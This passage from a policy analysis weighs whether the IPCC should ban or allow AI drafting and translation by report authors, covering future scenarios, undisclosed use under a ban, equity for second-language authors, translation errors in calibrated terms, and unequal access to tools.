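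Buck and colleagues see risks in both restricting and adopting AI, and use four possible futures to explore them. In the first, AI agents spread rapidly; in the second, people come to regard AI as more reliable than experts; in the third, researchers remain cautious; and in the fourth, the public turns against AI. An IPCC that had banned AI would be well placed for a backlash, but might look slow and incomplete if everyone else were using agents. One that relied heavily on AI might keep up with other users but would be badly placed for a backlash. The paper gives no probabilities for these futures, so they don't justify either extreme, but they do favour rules that the IPCC can tighten or loosen during a cycle.

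A ban can also hide the use it fails to prevent. Suppose 30% of authors would draft with a model if the rules allowed it, and a ban deters two-thirds of them. The remaining 10% of authors would have a reason not to declare it, so reviewers would not know which sections needed closer checking. Allowing drafting with disclosure would triple the amount of machine-written text, but reviewers could learn where it is. Which policy is safer depends on how often authors disclose and how well reviewers use the information, and neither is known.

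The equity argument for allowing AI starts with authors who write in a second language. A hydrologist in Mozambique may understand the evidence on floods better than anyone else on the chapter team, but need twice as long to write about it in English. UNEP's guidance for GEO-7 describes help for non-native English speakers as a strength of these tools, but its ban on generated text rules out much of that help. The cities rules go further and allow translation, so the hydrologist could write in Portuguese and have a model produce all the English text, while the judgement remained the hydrologist's own.

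Translation can also introduce failures. The Portuguese "muito provável" corresponds to the IPCC's "very likely", but a model might translate it as "highly probable", which reads well but has no defined probability range. A fixed glossary would prevent that error. If the author also submits the original text, a colleague who reads both languages can check whether the translation kept the other qualifiers.

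Allowing authors to use AI without providing the tools may help well-funded authors most. Skea and colleagues warn that the cost of research agents creates unequal access, and ask how to avoid shifting judgement from subject experts to the people most comfortable with AI. An author at a well-funded university may have the best current model, while the hydrologist has a free version that makes more mistakes. The IPCC could reduce that gap by giving every author the same tool and training, which would also leave its staff with fewer systems to test and log.
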